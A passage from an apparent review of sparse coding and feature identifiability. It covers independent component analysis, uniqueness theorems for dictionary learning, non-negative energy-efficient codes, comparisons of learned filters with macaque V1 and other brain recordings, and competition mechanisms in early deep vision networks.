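In Olshausen and Field's model, unit i is the coefficient aᵢ, which is paired with exactly one basis function. Each unit therefore stands for one pattern by definition, even before training, when the patterns are random. Training changed which patterns the units stand for, and the tests with pixels and gratings showed that the learned patterns depend on the data.

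The designers also chose to apply the penalty to each coefficient separately. If they had applied it to (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2 instead of a₁ and a₂, the network would have learned the same two edges, E₁ and E₂, with the same reconstructions and total cost, but the edges would have lain along the rotated axes. The first unit's basis function would have been (E₁ − E₂)/√2 and the second's (E₁ + E₂)/√2, so each unit would have responded to both edges.

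No modeller would have a reason to build such a network, since the coefficients exist only to carry the code. But the example separates two claims that the edge detectors of the 1990s are often taken to support together. The code consisted of edges because of the photographs, and the edges ended up in single units because the penalty applied to single units. In a network where sparseness arises differently or applies to other quantities, the same photographs would give no reason to expect edges in single units.

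## When sparse data determine the axes, 1994 to 2025

Olshausen and Field could check whether their algorithm had found the sources of artificial pictures, meaning the hidden quantities that generated them, but nobody can check this for photographs. It therefore matters whether a code that meets its objective must have found the sources, or whether some mixture of them could meet the objective equally well. Several theorems proved since the 1990s resolve this question for particular kinds of data and objectives.

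### Independent sources

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined independent component analysis as the search for a linear transformation that makes its outputs as statistically independent as possible. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle point out in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that this requirement removes the freedom to rotate the axes, which decorrelation leaves open.

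Comon's result applies to invertible, noiseless mixtures of independent sources. If at most one source has a Gaussian distribution, any linear transformation with independent outputs recovers the sources up to order and scale. For example, a unit might carry the second source multiplied by −3, but it carries no other source.

With two sources of variance 1, whitening leaves only the angle θ to find. A unit at that angle carries s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, and its kurtosis (again with 3 subtracted) is

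κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ,

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the kurtoses of the sources. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails, has a kurtosis of 3. Two Laplace sources therefore give 3 on the true axes, 1.88 at 30 degrees and 1.5 at 45 degrees, so a search for the highest value finds the sources.

Two Gaussian sources give zero excess kurtosis at every angle. No other statistic would identify the original axes, because the joint density depends only on s₁² + s₂², so it is the same in every direction and every rotated pair is also independent. If only one source is Gaussian, kurtosis still peaks along the other source's axis, and the Gaussian source lies at right angles to it.

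| Two sources of variance 1 | Kurtosis on the true axes | Kurtosis at 45 degrees | Mean absolute activity on the true axes | Mean absolute activity at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Uniform sources are spread evenly over their range, with no peak at zero. Comon's theorem doesn't require sparse sources, and independence still identifies uniform ones because their kurtosis is furthest from zero on the true axes. A learner that looks for sparse activity would choose the wrong axes, because the 45-degree mixtures have higher kurtosis and lower absolute activity. A sparseness penalty therefore needs the features to be sparse, and when they are dense it can favour units that mix them.

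### Non-negative sources

Firing rates and rectified activities cannot fall below zero. Plumbley (2002), in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis*, showed that when independent sources are also never negative, this limit can replace any measure of independence in recovering them. The method first whitens the observations without subtracting their mean, because subtracting it would destroy the information about where zero lies. Under certain conditions, a rotation of the whitened data then recovers the sources, up to order and scale, if and only if every output is non-negative.

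The main condition is that the sources are "well grounded", meaning that their probability density does not vanish just above zero, so values arbitrarily close to zero occur. If two sources of equal variance are rotated by a small angle θ, the second output becomes s₂ cos θ − s₁ sin θ, which is negative whenever s₂ is smaller than s₁ tan θ. At 10 degrees, the output is negative when s₂ is below 0.18 s₁, which happens in 15 per cent of inputs if both sources have the same exponential distribution. At 1 degree, it is still negative in 1.7 per cent of inputs. Rotating the other way makes the first output negative just as often.

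Sources that are often near zero therefore make a small rotation easier to detect in a limited sample, but the theorem only requires that they sometimes come near zero. Sources distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 meet this condition, although they are not sparse. Two sources that always lie between 1 and 2 fail it, because the smaller is never less than half the larger, so any rotation of up to 26.6 degrees in either direction leaves both outputs non-negative. The result therefore fails if each source has a constant background level.

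Oja and Plumbley (2004), in *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search*, turned the theorem into a learning algorithm. Its objective function reaches its minimum exactly when the outputs are non-negative, and they proved that the algorithm converges to the well-grounded sources. Few methods in this literature have such a guarantee.

### More features than dimensions

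A rotation returns only as many units as the data have dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary has more, and the proofs for these dictionaries rely on sparseness. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) consider inputs that are sums of at most k out of m basis functions. They ask whether a second dictionary of m basis functions that reproduces every input exactly, with at most k active units, must be the original dictionary apart from order and scale.

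Sparse data determine the axes if two conditions hold. First, different sparse codes must produce different inputs. If each code uses at most k basis functions, this requires every set of 2k basis functions to be linearly independent. Second, the data must include enough examples of every combination of k basis functions.

The proof is short when k is 1. Each input is a multiple of one basis function, and the second dictionary has to reproduce it with one unit. Two basis functions cannot share a unit, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the independence condition rules out. So each of the m basis functions has its own unit.

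When k is 2, inputs that combine basis functions 1 and 2 fill one plane, and inputs that combine 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet only along the line through basis function 1. A dictionary that covers every such plane with two units must have a unit on that line. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer intersect higher-dimensional spaces in the same way until only single basis functions remain.

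This also explains why the method cannot separate features that always occur together. If basis functions 1 and 2 never appear in any other combination, no other plane intersects theirs along either one. Any two directions within their plane then reproduce those inputs with two active units, so the data don't favor giving each feature its own unit, however sparse they are.

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein had proved a uniqueness theorem in 2006. As Hillar and Sommer describe it, the theorem requires every code to have exactly k active units, and it needs k + 1 examples of every combination of active units. Examples of the same combination must vary in all k dimensions open to them, and examples of different combinations must not line up by accident. The second dictionary's codes must meet these requirements too, and the second dictionary must also satisfy the independence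 condition. This is a problem because the second dictionary is the one a learner has found, and its properties are in doubt. Hillar and Sommer dropped every assumption about it except that its codes are sparse.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem for a given dictionary, with strengths drawn at random, also requires k + 1 examples of every combination of k basis functions. With 16 basis functions used two at a time, there are 120 combinations, so 360 examples suffice. Olshausen and Field's main experiment used 192 basis functions. If ten are used at a time, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ examples, but their network was trained on only about 400,000 patches. Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the edges learned from photographs.

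The number of dimensions is much less of an obstacle, because for typical random dictionaries the inputs need only a constant times k log(m/k) dimensions, which can be far smaller than m. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with image patches of 16 by 16 pixels that a random matrix had compressed to half as many numbers. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise. Correlating each unit's activity with the original patches revealed the familiar small striped patterns, so a unit can represent an edge even if its weights show no recognisable pattern.

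In that example, the features had their own units in the sparse coder but not in its input, a compressed signal in which each number was a random mixture of pixels. Recordings from the hippocampus of rats gave a similar result. Each electrode picked up a mixture of many neurons, but sparse dictionary learning extracted components that were each active in one part of the animal's surroundings, which no single electrode had shown clearly. The sparse code can be unique even if the features overlap across all the units of the layer under study.

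Uniqueness also doesn't ensure that a learning algorithm finds the right code. The optimisation can get stuck in a poor solution, and sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn partly different dictionaries. Dictionary size matters too. A dictionary with fewer than m units can't reproduce all the inputs within the limit of k. If it has more than m, it can include a separate unit for a common pair of features and stay within the limit, so the original dictionary is no longer the only solution.

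### Non-negative units that save energy

Sparse coding and independent component analysis use objectives chosen to separate sources. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) asked whether more ordinary constraints would also separate them. They required each unit's activity to be nonnegative and penalised energy use, measured as the sum of squared activities. The penalty alone favours no particular axes, but the nonnegativity constraint means that each unit needs a baseline high enough to keep its activity from falling below zero.

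Suppose two independent variables, e₁ and e₂, are each uniform between −1 and 1. The aligned units e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1 have an average energy of 2.67. The rotated units 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ can each fall as low as −1.4, so each needs a baseline of 1.4 to stay nonnegative, and the average energy rises to 4.59. Mixing takes more energy because the variables are independent, so the extreme values that push a mixed unit lowest sometimes occur together.

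The theorem extends this to a network that receives only a mixture of the variables and must reconstruct it from weighted sums of its units' activities. It assumes that the mixing preserves right angles and scales all the variables equally, that the total squared read-out weight is fixed, and that there are at least as many units as variables. Then each unit depends on at most one variable in every linear code with the lowest possible energy. Several units may depend on the same variable, since four copies at half strength use no more energy than one at full strength.

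In simulations by Whittington and colleagues, a sparseness penalty separated the variables only when they were already sparse. With six uniform variables and a hidden layer of 188 units, the penalty failed, as expected from the uniform row of the table above. Linear networks separated those variables only when all three of non-negativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty were imposed. When the inputs were six categories, only one of which was present at a time, a sparseness penalty gave each category its own units, as did non-negativity combined with the activity and weight penalties.

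The main theorem as published was false because it did not assume that the code is linear in the variables, an error Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted. The corrected version includes a counterexample built from two 45-degree mixtures, u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Four rectified units carry the positive and negative parts of u and v, one part each. Each unit is silent when its part is absent, so none needs a baseline. Although every unit responds to both variables, the code's energy is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with the same total read-out weight, and no non-negative code can do better.

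Splitting e₁ and e₂ themselves into positive and negative parts also gives an energy of 0.67, because u² + v² equals e₁² + e₂². Minimizing energy therefore favors neither the aligned nor the rotated code in this example. This seriously limits how far the theorem applies to modern networks, whose units often rectify in this way. Whittington and colleagues did find that deep rectified networks separated the variables in simulation, though when they cubed the inputs to make them nonlinear, only the later layers did so. For nonlinear codes, the evidence comes from such experiments rather than from the theorem.

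### Missing corners

Real variables are seldom independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly how much dependence a linear, non-negative, energy-saving code can tolerate before it mixes variables. For two variables with their means subtracted, and signs chosen so that neither extends further below zero than above it, the code keeps them in separate units if

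(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Each minimum is over the whole data set, and the angle brackets stand for an average. The left side grows with the baseline that a mixed unit would need, and the right side with the baselines of two separate units. If the inequality fails for any pair of weights, the best code is at least partly mixed.

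The inequality always holds if the extreme values of the two variables occur in every combination, so that a plot of one variable against the other has data in all four corners of a rectangle. This is true even when the variables are correlated. An empty corner lowers the baseline a mixed unit needs, and if enough of the corner is missing, mixing becomes more efficient than using separate units.

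The earlier example of Barlow's two fibres, where B fires without A in only one of 1,000 intervals, shows how much can depend on one corner. A code with one unit for A and one for B has a total energy of 159. A mixed code could have one unit for A − B and one for B. In the single interval when B fires alone, A − B is −1, so that unit needs a baseline of 1 throughout, and the total energy is 1,179. Without that one interval, the mixed code needs no baseline and costs 99, against 158 for the separate code. (Barlow's own unit for "A and B differ" escaped the problem because it was not linear.)

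Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this sensitivity in a simulation where removing a single data point turned a separated code into a mixed one. The sensitivity depends on their assumption of perfect reconstruction. When they let the network give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very improbable points. A network that tolerates errors may therefore merge two features that occur separately only once in a thousand inputs, even though the exact theory would keep them apart.

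They also trained a rectified network on images with one lit pixel to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. The hidden units separated the two variables when all combinations occurred. They mixed the variables increasingly as combinations were removed from the corners, but removing the diagonal did not cause mixing. Correlations that left the corners occupied also caused less mixing than empty corners with the same amount of statistical dependence. An autoencoder trained on more realistic images showed the same pattern. The experiments used small, controlled sets of variables, but they suggest that the principle holds under some nonlinearity.

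The theory could also explain why two experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at a regular lattice of positions, gave conflicting results. The first kept the possible rewards in fixed positions, so many combinations of place and reward never occurred, and the cells' firing shifted towards rewarded places. The second included periods with randomly placed rewards, and the firing remained purely spatial. In simulated networks, position and reward stayed in separate units until every room had fixed rewards. But the explanation came after the recordings, and nobody had yet tested it with a new experiment.

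A unit can also appear mixed when it isn't. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracks three objects with correlated positions, and each unit represented one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find units that seemed to respond to both, when they responded only to the third.

The condition above assumes that the variables are directly available to the network. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) later gave a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering sources in one form of semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, where data are weighted sums of non-negative activities and the weights can have either sign.

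The 2024 theory requires more units than variables, so that every variable can have its own unit and a linear readout can recover all of them exactly. No linear readout can exactly recover two independent variables from one unit. When a network has many more features than units, reading out the features involves some error, and the comparison of baselines no longer determines which features share a unit.

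## Tests of the sparse coding account in the brain, 1998 to 2026

We can't tell from the uniqueness theorems whether a code learned from photographs is the right one, but neuroscientists can compare it with V1. If V1 uses a sparse code for natural images, the filters learned by sparse coding and independent component analysis should have the same range of shapes as the receptive fields of simple cells, and V1 activity should be sparse.

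### Four matches and one mismatch

In *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (1998), van Hateren and van der Schaaf ran independent component analysis on 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns. A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels from about 100 consecutive photographs. They compared the distribution of each property of the resulting filters with published measurements from macaque simple cells. A low p value in their test means the two distributions differ.

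| Property | p value |
|---|---|
| Range of spatial frequencies | above 0.26 |
| Range of orientations | above 0.18 |
| Length of the field | above 0.68 |
| Ratio of length to width | above 0.47 |
| Preferred spatial frequency | below 0.001 |

The four matches are real, but the test was lenient. The filters varied with the photographs, and a series from a grassy waterside gave a noticeably different set from a series taken inside a wood. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf treated this variation as the uncertainty of the prediction, which widened the error bars and made the prediction harder to reject. They also stretched the length scale until the curves agreed, so they tested only the shape of the length distribution.

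The mismatch was in scale, as nearly all the filters were close to the finest scale the pixel grid allows, whereas simple cells cover a broad range. Early results with video suggested that adding motion would produce filters at lower frequencies. About 30 per cent of the filters in the first runs had no orientation and covered only a few pixels. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf considered these an artefact of the grid and left them out. In later runs they discarded about a quarter of the dimensions of the data beforehand, and all the remaining filters were oriented.

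### Blob-like fields

Two populations of cells can match on each property separately and still have differently shaped receptive fields. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, measured whole two-dimensional fields in anaesthetised macaques. He showed the animals rapid sequences of gratings and worked out each cell's field from the gratings that preceded its spikes. Even tiny eye movements would corrupt such a measurement, and mainly for this reason he kept only 70 of his 107 measurements.

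He fitted a Gabor function to each field and described its shape with two numbers,

n_x = σ_x f and n_y = σ_y f,

where f is the frequency of the stripes, σ_x is the spread of the field across them and σ_y its spread along them. These numbers stay the same if the field is moved, turned or magnified. In a symmetric field with n_x = 0.2, the stripes on either side of the central one have only 4 per cent of its strength, and the field looks like a blob or a single bar. With n_x = 0.6 they have 71 per cent and the next pair has 25 per cent, so the field has several visible stripes.

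The macaque fields lay roughly along a curve, from round blobs near zero to fields with several long stripes. The filters from independent component analysis clustered in one small region of this plot. Those from a 2001 version of Olshausen and Field's model were more scattered, but most also had too many stripes. Neither method produced a significant number of blobs. Cells with blob-like fields are broadly tuned for orientation, and cells with such broad tuning are common in every layer of macaque V1.

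For independent component analysis, Ringach used filters from van Hateren's group, taken from a reduced-dimension version that had no unoriented ones. Including those would probably not have removed the mismatch with V1, since they responded to the finest detail and the blobs in V1 respond to coarse patterns. Ringach thought it premature to reject the principles behind the models, because the predicted shapes depend on the choice of images, image filtering and fitting algorithm, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly.

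### Fewer active units and more varied fields

The choice of penalty turned out to matter a great deal. Olshausen and Field's penalty grows with the amount of activity. *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input* (Rehn and Sommer, 2006) instead applies a fixed penalty θ to each active unit, whatever its activity. A unit with activity a can lower the error term by at most a²/2, so using it lowers the sum of error and penalty only if a²/2 exceeds θ. At the paper's setting of θ = 0.31, this rules out any activity between zero and about 0.79.

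Rehn and Sommer trained their own network and Olshausen and Field's model on photographs, giving each three times as many units as input dimensions. They then compared 447 units from their network and 302 from the older model with 146 macaque cells that Ringach had supplied. Their network, which has a fixed penalty for each active unit, learned blobs, edge detectors and fields with many stripes, in proportions close to those of the cells. The older model learned mostly edge detectors. Ringach had also found that simple cells cluster into symmetric and antisymmetric types. The new network reproduced both clusters, in somewhat exaggerated form, while the older one lacked the symmetric cluster. Rehn and Sommer attribute the difference to their network using fewer units for each image, so that each unit learns from a smaller and more tightly selected sample of images.

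The result was a fit as well as a prediction, because θ was chosen for each network to match the biological receptive fields as closely as possible. The comparison between the two networks is still fair, since both were fitted this way, but their agreement with the cortex is less impressive than it would have been with θ fixed in advance.

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, asked whether real neurons could learn a sparse code. In Olshausen and Field's rule, the change in a connection depends on the whole reconstruction, and so on the activity and weights of every other unit. A synapse is unlikely to have access to that information. Zylberberg and colleagues instead used Oja's rule, which subtracts only the unit's own contribution from the input. They proved that, averaged over several images, it approximates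 Olshausen and Field's rule when activity is very sparse and uncorrelated. Foldiak's rules for inhibition and thresholds keep activity sparse and uncorrelated. Besides making the code economical, sparseness therefore lets each connection learn without information about the rest of the network.

Their network had 1,536 spiking units, six for each pixel, each with a target of 0.05 spikes per image. It learned small unoriented receptive fields, striped patches and long edges. Inhibition became strongest between units with overlapping fields, a pattern that Rozell and colleagues had built into their locally competitive algorithm.

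In a plot like Ringach's, 299 of the model's fields covered the whole region occupied by 116 macaque fields. This is a weaker result than matching how the macaque fields are distributed within that region. Zylberberg and colleagues had 250 recorded fields from Ringach, but the fitting procedure converged for only those 116, so the comparison left out more than half. Ringach supplied the cells for both of the improved models, so the two successes do not rest on independent samples of the cortex.

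### Does V1 become sparser?

Physiologists can also measure sparseness directly. A common index for one cell's responses to n images is

S = (1 − A)/(1 − 1/n),

where A is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses. With four images, responses of 10, 0, 0 and 0 give an S of 1, responses of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.22, and four equal responses give 0. Applied to many cells and one image, the same formula measures population sparseness. It depends only on how unequal the responses are. A cell that responds to one recognisable edge and a cell that responds to one arbitrary mixture can therefore have the same score.

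The best-known evidence for sparse coding comes from awake macaques. In 2000 Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, compared responses to natural scenes with and without stimulation of the area around a cell's receptive field. Stimulating this surround alone doesn't make the cell fire, but it changes the cell's response to what is in the receptive field. With the surround stimulated, single cells became more selective, the population became sparser, and pairs of cells became much less correlated, as we would expect if overlapping units compete. The result shows that interactions in V1 make activity sparser than the receptive fields alone would, but it doesn't show that the cortex has learned to make activity as sparse as possible.

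Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No Evidence for Active Sparsification in the Visual Cortex*, tested whether V1 actively makes its activity sparse. If V1 learns a sparse code from visual experience, its activity should become sparser as an animal grows up. They recorded responses to natural movies in ferrets of different ages and found that both population and lifetime sparseness fell with experience. In rats, sparseness was higher under anaesthesia than in the waking state, which also fits poorly with the idea that the working cortex actively keeps its activity sparse. Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 is not actively optimized to maximize sparseness.

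Berkes and colleagues recorded from the ferrets with 16 electrodes in a row, most of which picked up several cells at once. If neighbouring cells became less correlated with age, the recorded signal could become less sparse while every single cell stayed as sparse as before. For example, if an electrode records five cells, each active in 5 per cent of movie frames, the combined signal is active in 5 per cent of frames when the cells always fire together and 23 per cent when they fire independently. This is only a possible explanation, and it does not account for the rat results.

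Defenders of sparse coding replied more generally that a network that regulates its own firing rates can become less sparse as it learns and still end up with a fairly sparse code and realistic receptive fields. For example, if its units start out active for 1 per cent of images and their target is 5 per cent, learning raises their activity. This reply is sound, but if sparseness may rise or fall during learning, the direction of the change no longer tests the theory.

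Other recordings gave different results, partly because they measured different things. Calcium imaging in mice showed that more than 75 per cent of cells in the upper layers took part in each wave of spontaneous activity before the eyes opened. The figure was 36 per cent a day after eye opening and 12 per cent in adults. Mice raised in darkness went through the same change a few days later, so visual experience can't be its main cause. In *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009) showed natural scenes to anaesthetised ferrets and found large differences in response behaviour, which a single average for V1 would hide.

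Newer methods can record from thousands of single cells at once. In 2018 Shiming Tang and colleagues reported that only about 0.5 per cent of cells in the upper layers of V1 in awake macaques responded strongly to any given natural image, which is far sparser than earlier estimates. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded from about 10,000 cells in mouse V1 and found that the variance of the nth principal component of the responses fell roughly as 1/n, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first, whereas in a whitened code all the components would have equal variance. These recordings make it fairly likely that adult V1 is sparse, at least in its upper layers, but leave open whether it is sparse because learning maximizes sparseness.

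### Other ways to learn an edge

Even a perfect match between learned and recorded fields would not single out sparse coding if other learning rules produced the same fields. Brito and Gerstner, in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016), showed that a broad class of rules does so. Each rule changes a weight in proportion to its input and to some nonlinear function f of the unit's response y:

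Δw ∝ x f(y), where y is the weighted sum of the inputs x.

If the length of the weight vector is held fixed, this rule moves towards the weights with the highest average of F(y), where f is the slope of F. To see why the choice of f hardly matters, suppose two sparse sources each have variance 1 and the Laplace distribution from the discussion of independent sources.

| f(y) | Average of F along a true axis | Average of F at 45 degrees |
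|---|---|---|
| y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y³ | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| y − 2 above 2, otherwise 0 | 0.0148 | 0.0092 |

The linear rule does not favour any axis. The other two functions have very different shapes, but both favour the axis along which a single source lies, because both give extra weight to rare, strong responses. Brito and Gerstner found that sparse coding, independent component analysis and models of plastic neurons can all be rewritten in this form, and that a wide range of nonlinear functions produces orientation-selective receptive fields on natural images. Drix and colleagues add that the part of the function that strengthens weights has to stay over the tail of the unit's responses throughout learning. Modellers usually ensure this with a fixed weight length or a moving threshold.

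In 2011 Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng applied k-means clustering to whitened patches of photographs, and many of the cluster centres became localised edges. K-means assigns each input to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it. This is in effect Rumelhart and Zipser's competitive learning with a different measure of distance, so the oldest kind of competition in this history also finds edges when the photographs are whitened first.

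A defender of sparse coding can argue that some of these rival models are related to it. Clustering is the extreme case of a sparse code, with one active unit per input, and Rehn and Sommer noted that their own network behaves much like clustering when the average number of active units is one. Defenders can also cite predictions about more than the shapes of receptive fields. In 2013, Mengchen Zhu and Christopher Rozell showed that the locally competitive algorithm, with a dictionary learned from photographs, reproduces many of the effects that a stimulus in the surround has on V1 cells. A single unit with a nonlinear Hebbian rule cannot show such effects because it has no neighbours.

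Edge-like fields are therefore weak evidence about which objective V1 optimizes. But Brito and Gerstner's result supports the claim about single units, because it means that features can come to lie along single units under many learning rules, provided that the input has sparse structure and each unit applies a nonlinearity to its own response. As with Oja's rule, the units still have to interact to learn different features.

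Olshausen and Field were cautious about how much their model explained. In a 2005 review, *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, they estimated that physiologists had characterised perhaps 40 per cent of the cells in V1, and that models accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in those cells' responses under natural conditions. They multiplied these rough figures to get 12 to 16 per cent, and put the understood share of V1 at 10 to 20 per cent. Part of their concern was that experimenters look for cells that fire readily to bars and gratings. Electrode recordings can easily miss a cell that fires very rarely, as a sparse code would require.

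### What one V1 cell represents

All these comparisons concern the shapes of receptive fields. Even if the models were right about every simple cell, it would still be unclear which single feature each cell represented, because orientation, position and scale are continuous.

In the published measurements that van Hateren and van der Schaaf used, simple cells most often had an orientation bandwidth of 30 to 40 degrees, measured between the points where the response falls to half its maximum. A cell with a bandwidth of 35 degrees gives at least half its maximum response to about a fifth of all orientations. If preferred orientations are evenly spread, each bar therefore produces at least a half-maximum response in about a fifth of the cells with the right position and scale. A half-maximum response in one cell might come from a strong bar 17 degrees from the preferred orientation or from a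 fainter bar exactly at it. Distinguishing the two requires several cells, as with the row of units in a Kohonen map.

The learned codes have the same property. Olshausen and Field's 192 basis functions sample a continuum of possible edges, and a network with more units would sample it more finely, so the number 192 reflects the size of the network rather than the content of the photographs. Ringach's plot also shows a continuous curve of shapes, although the division into symmetric and antisymmetric fields is more like a set of categories. So a V1 cell is a detector for a region of a continuous space, and the boundaries of that region depend partly on how many other cells cover the space.

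The axes of V1 do not appear to be arbitrary. Rotating the axes of two cells with distant receptive fields by 45 degrees would give two units that each respond to edges in both places, and physiologists do not generally find such cells. But this is partly because a V1 cell receives input from only a small part of the retina, which limits where its receptive field can be before any learning or competition begins. In the models, every unit started with connections to the whole patch and had to learn its position.

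A cell can also carry more than one feature. Katrin Franke and colleagues reported in 2025 that many cells in macaque V1, and in the later visual area V4, have a raised resting firing rate, which one visual feature increases and a different one lowers. An experimenter who looked only for what excites such a cell would find only one of the two features. The activity of a unit in Olshausen and Field's model can also rise or fall, but the two directions represent an edge and its photographic negative rather than two distinct features.

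### Concept cells and mixed selectivity

Better candidates for one feature per cell come from much further along the visual pathway. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight patients who had electrodes implanted as part of their epilepsy treatment. Of 993 units, some single cells and some small groups, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to quite different pictures of the same person, animal, landmark or object. One unit responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Such features must be learned, because they depend on knowledge of particular people and things.

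The concepts these cells respond to are also discrete and recognisable, unlike edges in V1. It is harder to tell whether each cell responds to only one concept, because the patients saw only about 90 pictures in a typical session. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such a cell responds to roughly half a per cent of the things a person recognises, which would be 50 things for someone who recognises 10,000. If the 90 pictures were chosen at random, a cell would respond to 0.45 of them on average, and about four in five of the cells that responded to any picture would respond to exactly one. Those cells would look like detectors for one concept, even if each also responded to 49 things that weren't in the experiment. Some cells respond to related people, such as two actresses from the same television series, which suggests that the 50 things may not be an arbitrary set.

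Results from the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory, are very different. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed 237 cells recorded while monkeys remembered sequences of two objects and used them in one of two tasks. Many cells responded to combinations of object, position in the sequence and task in ways that could not be explained by adding up separate effects. They call this nonlinear mixed selectivity and argue that it is useful.

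A two-feature example shows why units that respond to combinations are useful. Suppose one unit carries feature a and another carries feature b, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. No weighted sum of the two, compared with a threshold, can detect "exactly one is present", the trigger in Barlow's economical code. If a third unit, c, is active only when both features are present, then a + b − 2c is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. This benefit depends on the third unit's nonlinear response to the combination, and it is a reason for a network not to have one feature per unit. In the monkeys, the responses spanned fewer dimensions on trials with mistakes, which fits the idea that the mixing supports the task, although this correlation cannot prove it.

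Prefrontal cortex has inhibitory neurons and competition between cells, as V1 does. Inhibition alone therefore does not make each cell respond to one variable that an experimenter would name. A cell's selectivity also seems to depend on what the animal has to compute from the activity.

A much larger survey suggests that V1 is an exception. Lorenzo Posani and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 cortical regions of mice performing a decision task. Within a region, cells rarely fell into distinct groups according to what they responded to, and they did so only in primary sensory areas. A population without distinct groups can still have preferred directions, and some comparisons of brains with vision networks do find shared axes, so the absence of groups elsewhere doesn't show that the axes are arbitrary. It does mean that the textbook simple cell is a poor guide to what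 single neurons represent in the rest of the cortex.

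## Competition between units in vision networks, 2006 to 2024

Deep learning researchers borrowed target firing rates, lateral inhibition and winner-take-all competition from the older models, mostly to make image classifiers more accurate. Their networks had several layers, so the researchers could also test whether sparseness produces recognisable features beyond the edges found in the first layer. Most of these networks are no longer used, but later work has confirmed or revised several of the findings.

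### Corners in a sparse deep belief network

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed how to train a deep belief network, a stack of layers in which each layer learns to model the activity of the one below. The hidden units are either on or off, with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of their inputs, and they have no connections to one another. Left to themselves, such layers tend to learn codes that are not sparse. In 2007 Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, added a target rate p for each unit. Training minimizes

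−(log-likelihood of the data) + λ Σ (p − qⱼ)²,

where qⱼ is the average activity of hidden unit j over the training set. The target was 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second. In practice the penalty adjusted only each unit's bias, a constant added to its input, so it worked much like Foldiak's moving thresholds.

The first layer learned pen strokes from handwritten digits and oriented edges from patches of photographs. A second layer, trained on the activity of the edge units, learned combinations of a few edges that lay along one contour or met at a corner. Lee and colleagues compared these units with cells in V2, the visual area after V1, where Ito and Komatsu had recorded responses to pairs of lines meeting at various angles.

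| Population | Share with a preferred angle of 60 to 120 degrees |
|---|---|
| Second layer with the sparseness penalty | 17% |
| Second layer without it | 2% |
| V2 cells | 22% |

The comparison between the two networks is good evidence that sparseness mattered for the corners. It mattered less for the edges, since Lee and colleagues sometimes got edge filters without the penalty when they used suitable settings and trained for a long time. The match with V2 is weaker evidence about the brain, because layers of K-means clustering later reproduced some of the same V2 properties. Corner units also don't always detect only corners. Some units in the model, like some V2 cells, respond strongly when either of two lines is present.

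### Response normalisation and winner-take-all blocks

AlexNet, with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, included a form of lateral inhibition. It is a convolutional network, which applies each filter at every position in the image. A unit in such a layer usually means one filter together with its map of activities. After the first two layers, AlexNet divided the activity aᵢ of each unit by a number that depended on its neighbours at the same position:

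bᵢ = aᵢ / (2 + 0.0001 Σ aⱼ²)^0.75, with the sum over five units centred on i.

Under local response normalisation, an activity of 100 becomes 43.9 if the four neighbouring units are silent and 35.4 if one of them is also at 100. Division never silences a unit, so the rule sharpens contrast, as lateral inhibition does in the horseshoe crab, without selecting a winner. It also does little to align features with single units. If all the units shared one sum, the rule would divide every activity by the same number, and it would treat a rotated code identically because rotation leaves a sum of squares unchanged. The rule favours some axes over others only because each unit's sum covers a sliding window of five units.

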